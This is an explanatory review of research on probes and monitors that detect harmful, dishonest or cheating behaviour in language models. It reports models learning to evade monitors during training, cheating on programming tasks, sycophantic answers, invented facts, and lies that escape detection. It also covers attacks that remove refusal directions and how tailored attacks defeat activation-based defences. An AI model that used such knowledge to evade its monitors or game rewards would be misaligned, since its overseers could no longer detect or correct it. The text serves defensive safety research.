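Retraining probes after a model update has stronger support. In Duan's tests, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired probes without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. This met the repair standard in all 111 cases that needed repair. However, the standard was lenient. It required only recovering half the lost AUROC or reaching a final AUROC above 0.70, so developers would still have to check detection at their chosen false-alarm rate.

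Limiting the feedback a model gets from a monitor makes it harder for the model to learn what the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues compared penalising responses that a monitor flagged with dropping them from training. When the monitor was a probe, dropping them prevented the model's activations from drifting away from the probe, but the model still found ways to cheat that the probe missed. Dropping flagged responses brought no benefit when the monitor was a language-model judge. Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more, but also encouraged evasion and sometimes made the model's answers useless.

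These results come from training, not from attacks by users, but they suggest that a service shouldn't reveal its detector's exact scores. Even without the scores, a user can notice a refusal, a long delay or a switch to another model. Hiding these signs would give attackers less information, but it would also leave honest users unsure why their answer changed.

Adversarial training exposes a model or detector to attacks so that it learns to resist them. Updating a probe as the model changes is a limited version of this, and it worked much better than using a fixed probe. The resulting models also resisted two common attacks better than their starting models did, although DPO did better against one of them on Llama. Removing refusal directions changed their harmfulness scores by at most 0.07, whereas it raised the score of ordinary Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76. But the attacks weren't designed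 to defeat this defence, and earlier work has shown that tailored attacks can get around activation-based defences. HARC, which trains harmfulness and refusal to rise together, also needs to be tested against attacks designed to defeat it.

Keeping a monitor out of training gives developers another way to check whether a model has really improved. Cundy and Gleave recommend this, but the judges in Wong and colleagues' study shared weaknesses, which shows that a held-out monitor can miss the same things as the monitors used in training. Developers should therefore hold back monitors that use different data and methods. They should also limit how often they use these monitors, because repeatedly choosing the version of a model that scores best on a held-out monitor selects for whatever that monitor misses.

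Developers can also reduce the incentive to evade a monitor. When Wong and colleagues used easier programming tasks, the share of unmonitored training runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%. In medical conversations, easier tasks and better-designed monitors together reduced sycophantic answers to about the level seen in training without the faulty reward. The same changes helped much less when a probe was used to prevent invented facts in biographies, because the probe caught only about 30% of the false claims that emerged during training.

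The best reason for optimism is that models often retain useful information about harm or honesty even when one probe can no longer detect it well. The main reason for doubt is that an opponent may adapt faster than developers can find the new signal. Larger models could help either side. Cundy and Gleave found that lie detectors were more accurate in larger models, but they expect those models to need fewer examples to learn which lies escape detection. Their experiments found no clear trend with size and used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show which effect would be stronger in the much larger models that leading companies deploy.
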